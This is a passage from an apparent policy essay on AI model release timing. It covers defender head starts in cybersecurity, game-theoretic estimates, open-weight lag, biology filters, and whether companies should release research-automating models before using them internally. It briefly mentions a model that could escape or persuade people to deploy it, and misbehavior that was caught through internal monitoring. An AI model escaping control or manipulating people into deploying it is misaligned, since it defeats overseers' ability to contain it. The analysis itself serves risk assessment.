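*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models such a head start as a game in which an AI company decides how long defenders have a new model before attackers can get it. Defenders must find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview at the same time, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders were hardly better off. Giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks early brought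 the frequency back to 0.27. Withholding the model from both sides gave defenders no advantage, so the result supports programmes like Project Glasswing but not keeping a model entirely inside the company.

The 24 weeks should not be taken as a recommendation. The best head start was 12 weeks when the game had one flaw instead of two. GPT-5.1 played five imaginary security experts and estimated each step's success rate from benchmark results. The game also leaves out what the company does with the model while the public waits, so it doesn't address the AI Futures Project's main objection.

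Delaying release only holds back attackers who have no other source of a similar model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. After a year, about 61% of those attackers would have one (1 − e^−0.95 ≈ 0.61), compared with 50% of defenders. An embargo would then hold back a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. But it would also hold back amateurs, who have few other ways to get such a model and would gain the most from a release.

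In Commey's model, a head start works only if defenders finish protecting themselves before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. The chance of this is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ), where μ and λ are the yearly rates at which defenders finish and attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need three months on average (μ = 4) and λ is 0.95 as before, the chance is about 46% for a nine-week head start, the time between the announcement of Project Glasswing and the launch of Fable 5. For a 24-week head start, it is about 73%.

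Open-weight models limit how long a delay can help. They trail closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On Epoch's general index, they have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. Epoch also found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Holding back closed models may slow open ones too, because their developers probably train them partly on closed models' output.

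A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them later, so it has more reason to delay release than a company that runs its model on its own servers. In the meantime, it could narrow the gap between its internal and public models by offering the model as a hosted service and publishing the weights only after longer tests.

According to the AI Futures post, the biggest drawback of early release is plausibly that it helps rivals. Other companies could use a new model for their own research or train their models on its output, which would speed up progress and leave the leading company less room for caution. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block such uses, but these filters also affect the outsiders whose scrutiny is one of the main reasons for releasing a model. In replies to *Model access for third-parties*, safety researchers complained that Fable's safeguards had blocked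 some of their work. Verified researchers would need a version with fewer restrictions.

### Why biology and cybersecurity call for different answers

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much the same skill, because both have to find flaws. A filter that stops a model from finding them would also stop defenders from fixing them. Defenders can protect many computers within weeks by sending out an update, so even a short head start helps them. It makes sense to give them early access and release the full abilities later.

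Biology is less favourable to defenders. A vaccine takes months at best to develop and distribute, so a six-week delay would achieve little. However, the AI Futures post points out that a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much. A company could release the model promptly and keep its biological filters in place indefinitely, with exceptions for vetted researchers. Fable 5.1 kept the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. This approach is unsuitable for open-weight models, because users can remove the filters.

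Filters make it easier to release a model without a long delay, since a company can restrict dangerous subjects and let the public use everything else. Filters can fail, but a delay can also fail if attackers find another model while defenders are still waiting for this one.

### Releasing a model before using it for research

In a footnote, the AI Futures post goes further and proposes that a company release any model that could nearly or fully automate AI research before using it for that purpose itself. The public would no longer lag behind the staff in this kind of work, and the company would see how the model behaved in less sensitive jobs before letting it help build a successor. The post suggests that a model too dangerous to use at all might also be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

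The clear advantage of this order over a test by a small team is that millions of customers would use the model in ways no tester had thought of. But those customers would bear the risk. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's worst behavior by monitoring its own staff's work with the model, and the same behavior in a public product could have damaged many other companies' systems. Monitored internal use on ordinary tasks, well away from training code, could provide some of the same evidence before public release.

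Companies would also dislike the rule for commercial reasons, because rivals could use a new model for research before its developer did. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as a benefit. It proposes requiring any company that uses a model internally to let researchers at rival companies use it too. Automating research would then bring less of a competitive advantage, so companies would have less reason to rush into it. To show how valuable that advantage is now, the post cites Anthropic's decision in August 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's coding tool ahead of the GPT-5 launch.

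The post admits that sharing would probably speed up AI progress in the short term by helping weaker companies catch up. A company could also evade the rule by offering rivals a worse version or charging an absurdly high price. Because companies would have to share models only with other developers, and perhaps trusted evaluators, the public would remain as far behind as before.

Tiered access would bring much of the benefit of the AI Futures proposal without requiring anyone to publish a dangerous model, provided that AI research was in the last tier. A company that wanted to start its research sooner would then have a reason to finish its tests quickly. Under a rule that delays only release, it can start the research before it finishes the tests.
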